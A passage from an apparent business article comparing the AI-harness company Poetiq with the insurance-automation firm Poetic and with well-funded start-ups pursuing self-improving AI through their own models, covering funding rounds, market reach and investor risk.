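Poetic, a similarly named insurance-automation company, raised only slightly more than Poetiq in its June round, at a valuation of $500 million. OpenAI is an investor, and Dina names AIG and SoFi among Poetic's customers. Because Poetiq sells a general method rather than a finished job for a particular kind of buyer, it could reach a wider market than Poetic, but each client has to work out what to use the method for.

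### Companies that train their own models

Other start-ups have raised or sought more money than Poetiq to pursue self-improving AI by a different route. Recursive Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Richard Socher and others, reportedly raised at least $500 million in 2026, about 11 times Poetiq's round. Mirendil, founded by former Anthropic researchers, was reportedly seeking about $175 million. Both want AI to do much of the research that produces better AI, which takes far more computing power than rewriting prompts and code around someone else's model.

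Their investors are taking a larger risk for a chance to own the improved model. Poetiq's investors have invested less, and they don't need Poetiq to build such a model. If Recursive Superintelligence or one of the big laboratories builds a much better model and offers it through an API, Poetiq can use its harness with that model the same day. It would still have to find the mistakes the model makes and clients for whom those mistakes are expensive.
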